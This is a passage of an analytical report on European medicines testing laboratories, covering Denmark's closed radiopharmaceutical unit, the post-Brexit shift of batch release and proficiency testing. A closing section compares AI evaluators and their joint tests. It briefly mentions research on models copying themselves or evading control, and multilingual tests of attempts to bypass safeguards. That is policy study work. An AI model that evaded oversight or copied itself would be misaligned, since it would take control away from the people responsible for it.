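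Malta's food checks show what can go wrong when a country is short of testing capacity. European Commission auditors examined how its Veterinary Regulation Directorate, which is separate from the medicines authority, checks farm animals and animal products for residues of veterinary medicines and pesticides. MaltaToday's *Audit reveals failings in food safety checks on farm meat* reports that Malta had tested only 44% of the planned samples and that a lack of enforcement staff was again a concern. According to MediaToday, sampling for 2023 began only in September, although EU rules require it to be spread over the year, and many samples were waiting because the directorate had trouble contracting laboratories.

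The directorate also failed to warn other countries about a mislabelled feed. It had traced undeclared drugs against a poultry parasite to the feed, which farmers had given to chickens right up to slaughter, but it neither entered the case in the EU's food alert system nor told the country that the feed came from. Malta itself relies on warnings of this kind for medicines.

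## What happens when a specialised laboratory is lost

A state that buys in its tests, as Malta does, depends on its suppliers choosing to keep offering them. The whole network depended on one small Danish team for official testing of radiopharmaceuticals until the end of 2024, when government staff cuts closed the team.

### Five people in Copenhagen

The team had two laboratory technicians and three analytical chemists. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2022 and 2023* (2024) described the laboratory as the only one in the network with the facilities and skills to test radiopharmaceuticals. The report came out in January 2024, so the network's dependence on one team was public months before the closure.

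Most of the team's work involved technetium-99m, a radioactive isotope that loses half its activity in six hours. It is used in 80% of diagnostic nuclear medicine, according to EMA's *Radiopharmaceuticals EU-IN Horizon Scanning Report* (2026). Hospitals can't stockpile it, so they draw it from a generator, a device in which a longer-lived isotope decays into technetium. They then add it to a kit, a vial of ingredients that carry the technetium to the right part of the body. The kits are not radioactive, so they can be shipped, and a laboratory in Copenhagen could test kits from anywhere in Europe.

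The chemists measured how much of the radioactivity was in the intended chemical form and checked whether it came from the intended isotope. They also checked that the company prepared its kits the way its instructions told hospitals to. A kit might pass in the company's laboratory with a little technetium and fail in a hospital that added the maximum, so the team tested kits across the range of activity the instructions allowed.

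Some tests followed a complaint from a hospital or a request from another official laboratory. Others followed changes to European standards or were part of the agency's own plan, which in 2022 and 2023 focused on products that had never been officially tested. The team shared all its radiopharmaceutical results with the network, whatever the product's route to market.

In August 2024 the Danish Medicines Agency's laboratory learned that the Danish government would cut 1,000 full-time posts across its ministries in 2025. The agency would therefore stop testing radiopharmaceuticals on 1 January, less than five months later. It reports that closing the unit took up much of the year.

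The laboratory had passed a joint audit by the network and the Danish accreditation body in 2023, and radiopharmaceuticals were within its certified field, so poor work was not the reason for its loss. Such audits examine how well a laboratory works, but they can't show whether its government will keep funding it.

### What the team had found

In its last three years, the team found results outside the specification in 15% of its controls, documentation errors in 46%, and errors that could affect the medicine's stability in 8%. These categories may overlap, since one product can have several faults.

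The 15% looks high compared with the network's 3.4% for jointly authorised products in 2023. In 2024 the Danish Medicines Agency found some fault in 39.8% of all its controls, mostly in labelling and very rarely in laboratory analysis.

However, the team chose products partly by risk, so the 15% does not estimate the share of radiopharmaceuticals on the market that are defective. In an invented example, if a tenth of products are risky and fail 30% of the time, while the rest fail 2% of the time, the failure rate for the whole market is 4.8%. A laboratory that takes half its samples from the risky tenth will see 16% fail, over three times the true rate. Testing products after complaints raises the figure further, because hospitals complain only when something seems wrong.

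The agency doesn't say how many controls the percentages are based on, which makes them harder to interpret. Three failures in 20 controls would be compatible with an underlying rate from about 3% to 38%, and 15 in 100 with one from about 9% to 24% (95% confidence intervals).

The results are still good evidence that the testing was worthwhile. Companies test their products before selling them, so a failure found by the official laboratory was probably one the company had missed or measured differently.

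### What Denmark can still check

Denmark still reviews the documents for radiopharmaceuticals, including the evidence that a company's test methods work. It also checks labels and inspects the companies and hospital departments that make these products. Inspectors can ask laboratory staff to join them as specialists in analysis. These checks should catch many of the documentation errors that the team used to find.

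Without laboratory testing, regulators can't show whether a particular vial meets its specification. They may also miss a method that seems sound in the documents but fails in use, as happened when a reference standard would not dissolve in the approved volume of solvent.

One published case shows how a fault can be discovered in patients. *Issues with the European Pharmacopoeia Quality Control Method for 99mTc-Labelled Macroaggregated Albumin* (Jensen, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a technetium product used for lung scans, whose protein particles are supposed to lodge in the small blood vessels of the lungs. After switching to a new batch, clinicians saw unwanted radioactivity in the liver and spleen. As its title indicates, the paper also questions the official European method for checking the product.

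The hospital complaint that the Danish team investigated in 2022 or 2023 concerned the same type of product and the European test for it, so it may have been the same case. A reviewer could confirm from documents that the company had followed the official method, but someone had to handle the radioactive product to find out whether the method itself was at fault.

Hospitals provide some protection, because their staff prepare the kits and see the scans. But a single hospital may not be able to tell a bad batch from a mistake in its own preparation, and it cannot make a company change its method.

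Denmark's remaining knowledge may also fade, and reviewing a company's test data is harder for someone who has not run the test for several years. In 2024 the laboratory had a place in the European Pharmacopoeia's expert group on radiopharmaceuticals, which works on the official quality standards. The laboratory's list for 2025 does not include that group, although a Danish subcommittee still comments on draft standards.

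The Danish Medicines Agency no longer lists radiochemistry among the types of testing its laboratory does, and the difficulties section of its 2025 report reads "Nothing to report". No laboratory is known to have taken over the work.

### Growing use

Doctors in the EU carry out around 10 million procedures with radiopharmaceuticals a year, 90% of them diagnostic. If 80% of the diagnostic procedures use technetium, the products the Danish team concentrated on are used about seven million times a year.

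The closure came as research on radiopharmaceuticals was expanding. EMA reported in April 2026 that about 50 clinical trials of these products had started in 2015 and more than 100 in 2024. The number of planned or ongoing trials of those that treat disease rose from three in 2018 to 80 by mid-2025.

The number of products needing official tests will grow much more slowly than that. Many trials fail, and the EMA expected only three applications for central approval of radiopharmaceuticals by the end of its forecast period in 2027. The EU had approved 20 centrally, five of them for treatment. Hospitals also make many radiopharmaceuticals without a marketing authorisation, and national rules on these vary.

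The shift towards treatment matters more than the number of trials. A poor-quality diagnostic product may blur a scan or expose a patient to unnecessary radiation. A therapeutic product contains an isotope chosen to destroy tissue, so it can do serious damage if it reaches the wrong organ. Some of the new isotopes are also harder to test, because they decay through a chain of other radioactive substances and their required purity is difficult to define.

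Some national authorities have little in-house expertise in this field. They also find it hard to bring in outside specialists, because academics who work on these products often have conflicts of interest. The EMA recommends training, a European community of experts and better guidelines, but its recommendations don't mention official laboratory testing.

### The UK's departure from batch release

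Brexit removed a much larger laboratory, the MHRA's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), from the EU's batch release system. NIBSC issued 4,466 batch release certificates in the year to March 2019, according to Donatantonio (2019), in *NIBSC Highlights from 2018/19*. The whole network issued over 26,000 in 2018, including those for veterinary products, according to EDQM's *OMCL Network discusses strategy and reviews past year’s activity at annual meeting* (2019). NIBSC's share was roughly a sixth, although the two counts cover slightly different periods and perhaps different products.

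Everyone involved had 45 months' warning before EU rules stopped applying in the UK. The UK gave notice on 29 March 2017 and left on 31 January 2020, and EU rules continued to apply until 31 December 2020, according to BASG's *BREXIT* (2021). The trade deal that followed did not cover official batch release, so the EU and the UK could no longer recognise each other's certificates, according to the EDQM.

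Manufacturers began to move well before the deadline. Donatantonio reports that NIBSC's batch release of vaccines and blood products had already dropped by 46% compared with 2017. Plasma pool testing was 40% higher in March 2019 than a year earlier, but then fell sharply. The UK had originally planned to leave that month, so companies may have hurried to get their plasma tested while British results still counted. Donatantonio attributes the changes to uncertainty among manufacturers, and notes that NIBSC's income fell.

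The work that moved was therefore mainly testing vaccines and blood products, but Donatantonio does not list the products or the laboratories that took them on. At least one difficult skill was also found outside Britain. NIBSC ran a yearly workshop, open to other European official laboratories, on a test that uses genetically modified mice to check whether live polio vaccine could damage the nervous system.

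NIBSC went on testing while the work moved. Its *Update on Official Control Authority Batch Release (OCABR) testing* told companies that the UK would keep its full membership rights during the transition and that they could continue to sell NIBSC-certified batches in Europe. A company could therefore set up a new laboratory while the old one still handled its products. The laboratories' plans for Brexit were "once again" a main topic of the batch release session at the network's 2019 meeting in London.

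A laboratory needs time to prepare to test a vaccine. Sciensano, Belgium's official laboratory, warns companies that more than a year can pass between the decision to market a vaccine and the sale of the first batch, not counting product development and approval. Part of that time is spent transferring test methods to the laboratory. *How to Build NCL Competences* (Tesolin, 2025), also from Sciensano, lists training, protocols for transferring methods and a supply of reagents as the main requirements for building expertise. The process might be faster for a vaccine already on the market, because its test methods are well established. Even if each vaccine took as long as Sciensano describes, a laboratory had time to take on two or three in succession before British certificates lost their validity.

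The evidence that the other laboratories could absorb the work is reasonable but indirect. They took on COVID-19 vaccines just as NIBSC left, with the first batches coming through eight days before the transition ended. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2023) credits early preparation and work-sharing for the immediate release of large numbers of doses, and in 2022 the network released over 1,700 batches of these vaccines without British help. But COVID-19 vaccines had top priority, so less urgent products may have waited longer. The network's totals can't be used to check this, because the 26,000 certificates in 2018 include veterinary products and the 11,900 batches in 2023 do not.

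Some companies were late despite the long notice. In January 2021 BASG reported that some had still not moved their own batch testing and release out of the UK. These manufacturers' checks are separate from the official ones but had the same deadline.

### Why one loss was easier to repair

When the UK left the EU, NIBSC's certificates lost their legal force there, but its expertise remained. It still tests vaccines and plasma pools, according to its *Control Testing*, and its guidance for companies explains that it has offered to test batches for the EU as a subcontractor to a European official laboratory. An EU laboratory whose instrument broke down could therefore, in principle, still get help from Britain. When the Danish unit closed, by contrast, the network lost the team and kept only its past results, in the shared database.

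The length of notice also made a large difference. Suppose a new laboratory needs 15 months to set up a test and starts on the day it receives notice. With 45 months' notice, it would be ready two and a half years early. With the Danish team's notice of under five months, there would be no official testing for more than ten months. For radiopharmaceuticals, 15 months may be optimistic, because a laboratory starting from nothing would also need special equipment and permission to handle radioactive material.

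Companies had a strong reason to replace NIBSC, because some EU countries do not allow a vaccine to be sold without a valid certificate. The Danish team did market surveillance, which companies do not need in order to sell a technetium kit, so sales continued when the testing stopped. A gap in surveillance can therefore last for years because no one is forced to fill it, even though it may matter just as much to patients.

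The Danish government also had little reason to consider the effect on other countries. It cut five posts, 0.5% of its target, while patients across Europe lost the benefit of the testing. This is the free-rider problem that Olson and Zeckhauser described, seen from the position of the country providing the service. If a team and its equipment cost €500,000 a year, an invented figure, the 30 EU and EEA states could have kept the unit open for less than €17,000 each per year. The Danish Medicines Agency does not mention any offer to share the cost.

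A second laboratory could have continued the tests and trained a replacement for the Danish team. The network aims to have two laboratories for each product, but only for batch release, so that aim did not cover this work. The Danish unit was like the single centres in the earlier reliability calculation, where one closure is enough to lose a technique.

The network still has at least one other sole provider. According to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Experimental Batch Testing*, only one institute in Europe, in Germany, does official batch testing of allergens, which doctors use to diagnose and treat allergies. A large federal institute is probably less likely than a five-person unit to lose a whole speciality in a round of staff cuts. If it did, the other laboratories would have to learn the work with no other team to teach them.

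## Whether different laboratories get the same results

A second laboratory can back up the first only if it would get the same result. Suppose a tablet must contain at least 95% of its stated dose and actually contains 96%. A laboratory whose method gives results two percentage points too low would report 94% and fail it, while one with an accurate method would pass it. Under mutual recognition, other states would accept whichever result they received. Batch release carries a further risk, because the company chooses the laboratory and might learn which one is lenient.

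The network checks whether laboratories get the same results mainly through its Proficiency Testing Scheme. According to EDQM's *A European Scheme Open to the General European OMCLs Network*, the scheme's main purpose is to ensure that members' results are comparable and that members maintain their performance. 許 and colleagues report that the EDQM had organised 244 proficiency tests by May 2024, of which 135 were chemical and 109 biological.

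### How a proficiency test works

The organiser prepares material uniform enough that every laboratory receives effectively the same sample. Each laboratory analyses it independently and reports a result by a deadline. The organiser then compares the results with an assigned value. This can be a reference value, known from how the sample was made or from a very accurate measurement, or a consensus value calculated from the participants' results.

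A consensus is cheaper, but its accuracy depends on how many laboratories take part and how good they are. In 2023 the EDQM's chemical tests averaged 95 participants and its biological tests 21. Some participants were from companies, hospitals and universities. If individual results scatter equally, a consensus of 21 laboratories is about twice as uncertain as a consensus of 95 (√(95/21) = 2.1).

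The usual score is the z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory, and any other score is questionable. If the assigned value is 100 mg and σ is 1.5 mg, a laboratory that reports 102.4 mg scores 1.6 and passes, while one that reports 95.2 mg scores −3.2 and fails. If the organiser had set σ at 3 mg, the second laboratory would have scored −1.6 and passed too, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing σ.

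Some organisers instead use the percentage difference from the assigned value. By this measure, the laboratory that reported 95.2 mg had a result 4.8% too low. *Proficiency of European GMO control laboratories to quantify MON89788 soybean* describes a test that used this measure for genetically modified soybean in meat pâté.

A single score cannot distinguish a biased method from random error in the analyst's work. KWR (2025), a Dutch water research institute, also uses Youden plots in its proficiency tests, which show each laboratory's result on one sample against its result on a similar one. A laboratory that is too high on both probably has a systematic error, while one that is high on the first and low on the second probably has poor repeatability.

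A laboratory with a poor result should look for the cause, correct it and test again. In 2025 the biological team at the Danish Medicines Agency got a result outside the limits in a comparison on particulate contamination, then an acceptable one in the follow-up. The agency doesn't give the cause, so it is unclear whether the team fixed a fault or just did better the second time. A year earlier, the laboratory had passed another organiser's test for particles too small to see. *EDQM publishes Guidance for root-cause Analysis of non-satisfactory external Quality Assessment Results* discusses the EDQM's guidance on finding the root cause of poor results, in connection with blood establishments.

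### Four unknown tablets

According to the EDQM, many official laboratories began to do more work for customs, police and courts in the 2000s. Since 2007, the EDQM has tested whether these laboratories can identify the active substance in a "suspicious unknown product". In 2025, 28 laboratories took part in the fourteenth exercise, SUP014. Each received a vial of four tablets and could use any method to identify the substance. Measuring the amount was optional.

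The Danish Medicines Agency identified the antibiotic doxycycline by liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry and measured the amount with an ultraviolet detector. Its measurement was within 10% of the consensus. The results of the other 27 laboratories do not appear to be public, so SUP014 gives no failure rate for the network.

Denmark's success is reassuring but limited evidence, because its method was a targeted screen, which looks for substances on a list, and doxycycline is a common drug. A newly invented drug would be harder to identify. Miquel notes that the samples in these exercises can be ordinary medicines or real falsified products, so the difficulty probably varies from year to year.

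A margin of 10% is good enough for telling the police what a tablet contains, but too wide for checking an authorised medicine with limits of 95% and 105%. A laboratory whose results were always 8% too low could pass the exercise and then fail tablets that meet those limits.

### Pass rates in biological tests

The network's meetings provide better figures for biological tests. The 2023 results below are from 許 and colleagues, and the 2024 results are from 鄧 and 侯.

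| What the laboratories tested | Year | Laboratories scored | Satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C virus in plasma | 2023 | 23 | 23 (100%) |
| Parvovirus B19 in plasma | 2023 | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Hepatitis E virus in plasma | 2023 | 17 | 16 (94%) |
| Flu vaccine potency | 2023 | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Potency of clotting factor VIII | 2023 | 24 | 24 (100%) |
| Hepatitis C virus in plasma | 2024 | 24 | 23 (96%) |
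| Parvovirus B19 in plasma | 2024 | 23 | 21 (91%) |
| Hepatitis A virus in plasma | 2024 | 22 | 21 (95%) |
| Total protein in immunoglobulin | 2024 | 21 | 17 (81%) |
| Prekallikrein activator in albumin | 2024 | 27 | 20 (74%) |

Across the six virus tests, 95% of results were satisfactory, compared with 80% across the other four. The virus figure may be slightly too high, because the organisers of the 2024 parvovirus test excluded one genetic type of the virus after the results differed unexpectedly. That was reasonable if the sample was faulty, but if some laboratories' methods work poorly on that type, the test's 91% satisfactory rate overstates their performance.

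The flu vaccine potency test had the lowest pass rate. Each laboratory tested three vaccines, each with four virus strains, for a total of 12 measurements. If a pass required all 12 to be within the limits, a laboratory with an independent 95% chance of success on each would pass only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). Four more laboratories would have passed if the organisers had allowed slightly more scatter between repeated measurements, raising the pass rate to 86%.

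The result for prekallikrein activator, a contaminant that can lower a patient's blood pressure, is more worrying. All the laboratories used a colour-based test, but they let the reaction run for between 10 and 60 minutes, and only two-thirds used the 10 minutes given in the European Pharmacopoeia. Fourteen of the 18 official laboratories passed, as did six of the nine others, but the difference is too small to say that official laboratories are better. A laboratory with an unsatisfactory score might still judge a batch correctly, since its result could be inaccurate but on the right side of the limit. But if it did release a bad batch, nobody would routinely catch the error, because only one official laboratory normally tests each batch.

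Pass rates were lower in the network's first proficiency test, in 1994. Only 27 of 41 laboratories (66%) got a satisfactory z-score for measuring how much ultraviolet light a sample absorbed, which is a fairly simple task. The laboratories have probably improved since then, but the tests differ too much to measure any improvement.

The meeting figures don't include how far apart the results were, and laboratories that pass can still differ. *Proficiency and Interlaboratory Variability in the Determination of Phthalate and DINCH Biomarkers* reports on a European project in which 28 laboratories measured traces of plastic softeners in urine over four rounds in 18 months. Performance improved most after the first round, and by the end 90% of results were satisfactory. Yet even among the laboratories that consistently passed, results varied by an average of 17% for the easier substances and 26%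 for the harder ones. Laboratories should agree more closely on the content of a tablet, which is far easier to measure than traces in urine, but a pass rate alone can't confirm that they do.

### Small and large laboratories

No published study appears to compare the scores of small and large official medicines laboratories. The middle-sized Danish laboratory reported satisfactory results in all six of the network's numbered proficiency tests that it entered in 2025. One was the difficult test for prekallikrein activator. The other five covered acidity, liquid chromatography, dissolution, gas chromatography and capillary electrophoresis, according to EDQM's *List of Proficiency Testing Scheme (PTS) Studies planned for 2025*. One laboratory's record can't settle the question, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only large institutes produce reliable results.

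Comparing laboratories by staff numbers might also be misleading. The studies of cancer genetics and malaria microscopy described earlier linked accuracy to the number of samples a laboratory handled, and Norway's small laboratory tests many vaccine batches. It would make more sense to compare laboratories by how often they run the test in question.

One year's results would rarely be enough to show whether a laboratory's size matters. Four of the 21 laboratories in the immunoglobulin test did not pass. If ten of the 21 were small and size made no difference, there would be a 3.5% chance that all four failures were at small laboratories, so even that result, the most uneven possible, would be only moderate evidence that size matters. The EDQM could combine several years, since the ten tests in the table produced 24 unsatisfactory results, but it would need to include laboratories that seldom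 run a test. In 2023 the organisers left one such laboratory out of the scoring in each of the two potency tests.

The network recognises that lack of practice is a risk. Since 2022 it has issued guidance on techniques that a laboratory seldom uses and on when analysts need to requalify, according to 許 and colleagues.

### Adopting a manufacturer's method

Laboratories are more likely to get the same results if they use the same method. Milne explains that an official laboratory that adopts a manufacturer's validated method verifies its own performance with it but does not repeat the validation.

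After training its analysts, the laboratory runs system suitability checks to confirm that the equipment works properly for this test. It can then measure material of known strength several times, on different days, and compare the average and scatter with the performance established during validation. It can also test batches that the manufacturer has already tested.

Suppose the validation shows that results should average within 2% of the true value, with a standard deviation of no more than 3%. A laboratory that averages 98.9% of the true value over six runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8%, has verified the method. If it averages 96% instead, it needs to find out why before it releases any batches.

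The Swiss laboratory had much more to do when it set up its own protein test for immunoglobulins, because it had to validate the method. Its staff varied the days, operators, buffer solutions, columns and instrument settings, and checked the results against known concentrations.

Methods in the European Pharmacopoeia are also already validated. Accreditation auditors sometimes ask why a laboratory has not validated them again. 許 and colleagues describe how one laboratory satisfied its auditor by explaining how the Pharmacopoeia develops and validates its methods.

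A laboratory can't always copy a manufacturer's procedure exactly. According to 鄧 and 侯, the network adopted a position paper on necessary adaptations in February 2025. Each adaptation could also cause results to differ between laboratories, and a large one might require some new validation.

If many laboratories will need a method, the EDQM can try it in several of them first. It did this with a test intended to replace a guinea pig test for leftover tetanus toxin in vaccine material. Nineteen laboratories tried the first version and nine tried an improved one, and the variation between laboratories was acceptable. The project took nearly ten years.

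### What a good score can miss

Laboratories in a proficiency test know they are being tested, so they may give the sample to their best analyst or repeat a measurement that looks odd. The unknown tablets are "blind" only in that the laboratory doesn't know what is in them. An organiser could disguise test samples as ordinary ones by having an inspector submit them, but this would be difficult in batch release, where each sample comes with the manufacturer's records.

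A proficiency test also covers only a short period. A test held each spring could easily have missed the seasonal drift in the Swiss laboratory's protein results.

Routine samples can be harder to agree on than test samples. At the 2024 meeting, official laboratories described disagreements with companies over nitrosamines that form from the drug itself, often by reacting with traces of nitrite in other ingredients. One company reported that its product contained too little to detect, but the official laboratory's result was very different. Another company's documents showed levels within the limit, but the official laboratory found levels above it. 許 and colleagues do not say who was right in either case. The laboratories concluded that they needed common testing standards.

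Laboratories can also agree because they share the same error. Suppose a tablet contains 95 mg, but 19 out of 20 laboratories use a wrongly labelled reference standard and report about 100 mg. The consensus is then about 100 mg, and with σ at 1.5 mg, the one laboratory that correctly reports 95 mg scores −3.3 and fails. A reference value from an independent method would reveal the mistake. Shared error is also a risk when every laboratory follows the same official method, as the questions about the European test for the lung-scan product show.

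### Checking a sole specialist

Until it closed, the Danish radiopharmaceutical team had no other laboratory in the network to compare its results with. It therefore took part in the Radioactivity Proficiency Test Exercise 2023, run by NPL, the UK's national measurement institute, and the Danish Medicines Agency reports a satisfactory result. Judging by its name, the exercise tested how well the team could measure radioactivity. It probably did not test whether the team could determine how much of the radioactivity in a prepared kit was in the right chemical form, which was a large part of the team's work.

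Other tests could cover some of the remaining skills. In 2024 the radiopharmaceutical, chemical and biological teams all analysed the samples in a few proficiency tests. The agency doesn't say which tests, but the laboratory's list for that year included thin-layer chromatography, which radiochemists often use to separate the chemical forms of technetium. Tests like these can check parts of a sole specialist's work because other laboratories use many of the same techniques.

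These partial checks would not reveal a mistake in how the team prepared the kit or combined the steps. A hospital that prepares the same kits could have offered a fuller comparison, although it might not have had the equipment for every test. 鄧 and 侯 report that the network plans to set up a specialised centre in response to the Danish closure. A single centre would have the same difficulty, whereas two could test kits from the same batch and compare results.

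## Whether AI overseers could divide evaluation work

AI overseers are at least as unequal as medicines laboratories. A few can test the most advanced models before release, while some EU states have been slow to set up their authorities. Overseers have begun to share methods and test models together, but no law obliges them to accept each other's results.

### Staff, money and access to models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It has priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, and companies let it test leading models before release.

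Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a budget of about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according to IFP, a US think tank. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so the budget would pay for at most 43, with nothing left for computing or managers. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan.

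The European Commission's AI Office enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that over 40 of the office's staff work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of that unit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* suggests that recruitment may be slow.

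The AI Office has a legal power that partly makes up for its small staff. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information and, where necessary, access to a model. AISI and CAISI need a company's agreement to test a closed model, and so do independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit, and Irregular, a security company.

The body that most needs access to an AI model does not always get it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos can carry out large cyberattacks on its own, but weeks after its release the US agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access, according to IFP. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

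Each EU state must report the funding and staff of its AI authorities to the European Commission, but comparable figures for small states are hard to find. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act, acknowledges that states were late in setting up their national arrangements.

### Specialisms that already exist

AISI researches a broad range of areas, including cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, autonomy and human influence. Other bodies have a narrower scope or have become known for one kind of work.

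| Specialism | Bodies known to work on it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AISI, Irregular, CAISI | AISI and Irregular each keep a private set of tasks |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | CAISI with other US agencies; contractors for the EU AI Office | Test whether models help people to make weapons |
| Autonomy | METR, AISI | METR measures how long a software task an AI agent can complete |
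| Monitoring and control | AISI | Studies how to oversee a system that may not behave as intended |
| Languages | Singapore's institute, with partners | Compares safeguards across languages |
| Chinese open-weight models | CAISI, AISI | Compare them with leading American models |
| Complete AI systems | Singapore's institute | Advises on testing a whole product, not just the model inside it |

Nobody assigned these roles, and the table certainly leaves out some work, such as AISI's studies of chemical and biological misuse. The EU AI Office has come closest to dividing the work on purpose. In 2025 it offered €9 million for outside technical help, split into six lots, five of which each covered a category of serious risk, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

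### The institutes' network and its joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025, members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. France is a member in its own right, but an EU state such as Malta or Estonia takes part only through the EU.

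The institutes held their first joint test in November 2024. Experts from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, languages and its tendency to make up facts about a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results for the same model.

Singapore's institute led a larger exercise in 2025, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They gave two open-weight models, which anyone can download, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Humans and a language model graded the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the language model's grades did not always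 match the humans' grades.

A third exercise, also in 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on cyberattacks. The partners mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so they paid less attention to how well the models did.

These exercises are more like the gene therapy group's collaborative studies than a proficiency test, because no organiser scored each institute against a known answer. They show that institutes can divide project leadership by expertise, but not yet that two institutes working separately would reach the same result.

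The network has since agreed on some common methods. It completed its first guide in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members also divided up some of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to do when resources are short. Writing papers is much easier to divide up than testing models, but it gives smaller institutes a way to contribute.

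### The EU's plan for shared testing

The EU's AI Act provides for something close to a specialised centre. According to the European Commission's *Article 84*, the Commission must designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to test products when national authorities ask, develop new ways to analyse AI systems and give independent advice. EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* adds that they should work only for public bodies. The EU already uses similar facilities for other products under the same general law on market surveillance.

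Preparations began with a small two-year pilot, for which the Commission offered €1.5 million. Applications closed in May 2024. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* says the project was supposed to produce a tested set of procedures, training material for national authorities and recommendations for permanent facilities. At the American salaries that IFP assumes, the money would pay about two specialists for the two years.

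The Commission does not appear to have designated a permanent structure. Its *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which help companies try out AI products, have far more money. Each specialises in a sector, such as farming or cities, and has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, more than 25 times that of the pilot.

If the Commission designates a structure, a small authority could send it a suspicious product, much as Malta sends tablets to Britain. But "one or more" could mean only one, and the African plan for regional hubs has the same weakness.

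National authorities can ask a panel of independent scientists for help under EU rules reproduced by Springlex (2025). The AI Office also expects to rely on outside evaluators, but in mid-2026 it was still deciding what qualifications they should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss the question at a workshop planned for July. The EU is setting up its AI arrangements in a riskier order than the official medicines laboratories followed, since they had a common standard for competence long before they shared most of their present work.

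### The arguments for specialists and for breadth

More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks each AI company to take in several independent evaluation organisations, each with deep expertise in a different risk. It also asks that evaluators be free to say where they disagree with one another and with the company. Some signatories would presumably benefit from the work, but the case for specialists doesn't depend on their support, because a company's own staff are unlikely to be the best available experts on pathogens, power grids and software vulnerabilities all at once.

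*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes a way to choose among governments, their contractors, grant-funded groups and AI companies. It applies nine criteria in two steps to find developers who are both capable and suitable. An AI company may well be the most capable developer of a test for its own model but still be unsuitable, because it has a stake in the result.

Sharing would also save money, mostly on staff. A team of five at IFP's rate costs $1.75 million a year. If all 27 EU states employed such a team, they would spend about $47 million a year, mostly to repeat one another's work. Two shared teams would cost $3.5 million. The runs cost much less. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average in one study, so evaluating a model with a thousand runs, say 100 tasks with ten attempts at each, would cost about $10,000. Runs are getting longer, but even if each one cost 20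 times as much, a team would have to test about nine models a year before its runs cost more than its staff.

IFP makes the best argument for breadth. It points out that AI companies know far more about their models than governments do, and that officials often get general briefings that don't answer their most important questions. A government with its own experts can put a new question to them the same day, whereas a foreign institute may be busy or lack permission to share what it knows. No one can be sure which risk will matter next, so a country that has specialised in one may be badly prepared for another.

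But IFP is writing about the United States, and even there it doesn't propose that CAISI do all the testing itself. It expects other agencies to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because they already have the experts. It would also leave most testing of general ability to industry, while CAISI kept enough skill to run those tests itself and review them. A medicines authority does much the same when it sends out a test and checks the report. The case for breadth therefore supports understanding every important risk, which takes far fewer people than testing for every one.

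### Dividing the work by risk or by technique

Knowledge of the dangers themselves can be divided fairly well by type. Someone who can judge whether a model's advice would help to grow a pathogen doesn't need to know how to attack a computer network. The US splits work between CAISI and other agencies by type of danger, and the EU tender divides its lots the same way.

Running the test is harder to divide, because every specialist has to get the model's best performance. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it involves choosing prompts and tools and deciding how long to let the model work. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), researchers gave agents different budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks. It also helped with cyber tasks and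 mathematics, but on a set of healthcare questions every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. A biology team unaware of this work might stop its tests too early or waste money running them too long.

Some risks also overlap. AISI's work on autonomy includes whether a model can copy itself or evade attempts to control it, and a model might need cyber skills to do either. If separate institutes tested cyber skills and autonomy, one could report that a model is good at breaking into servers and the other could report that it sometimes ignores instructions, without either testing the two together.

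Medicines laboratories have general chemists and separate cell assay teams. AI overseers could divide evaluation work in a similar way, sharing a core group of people who run the models and adding specialists for each risk. No one seems to have tested whether this works better than keeping a complete team for each risk.

### Accepting another body's result

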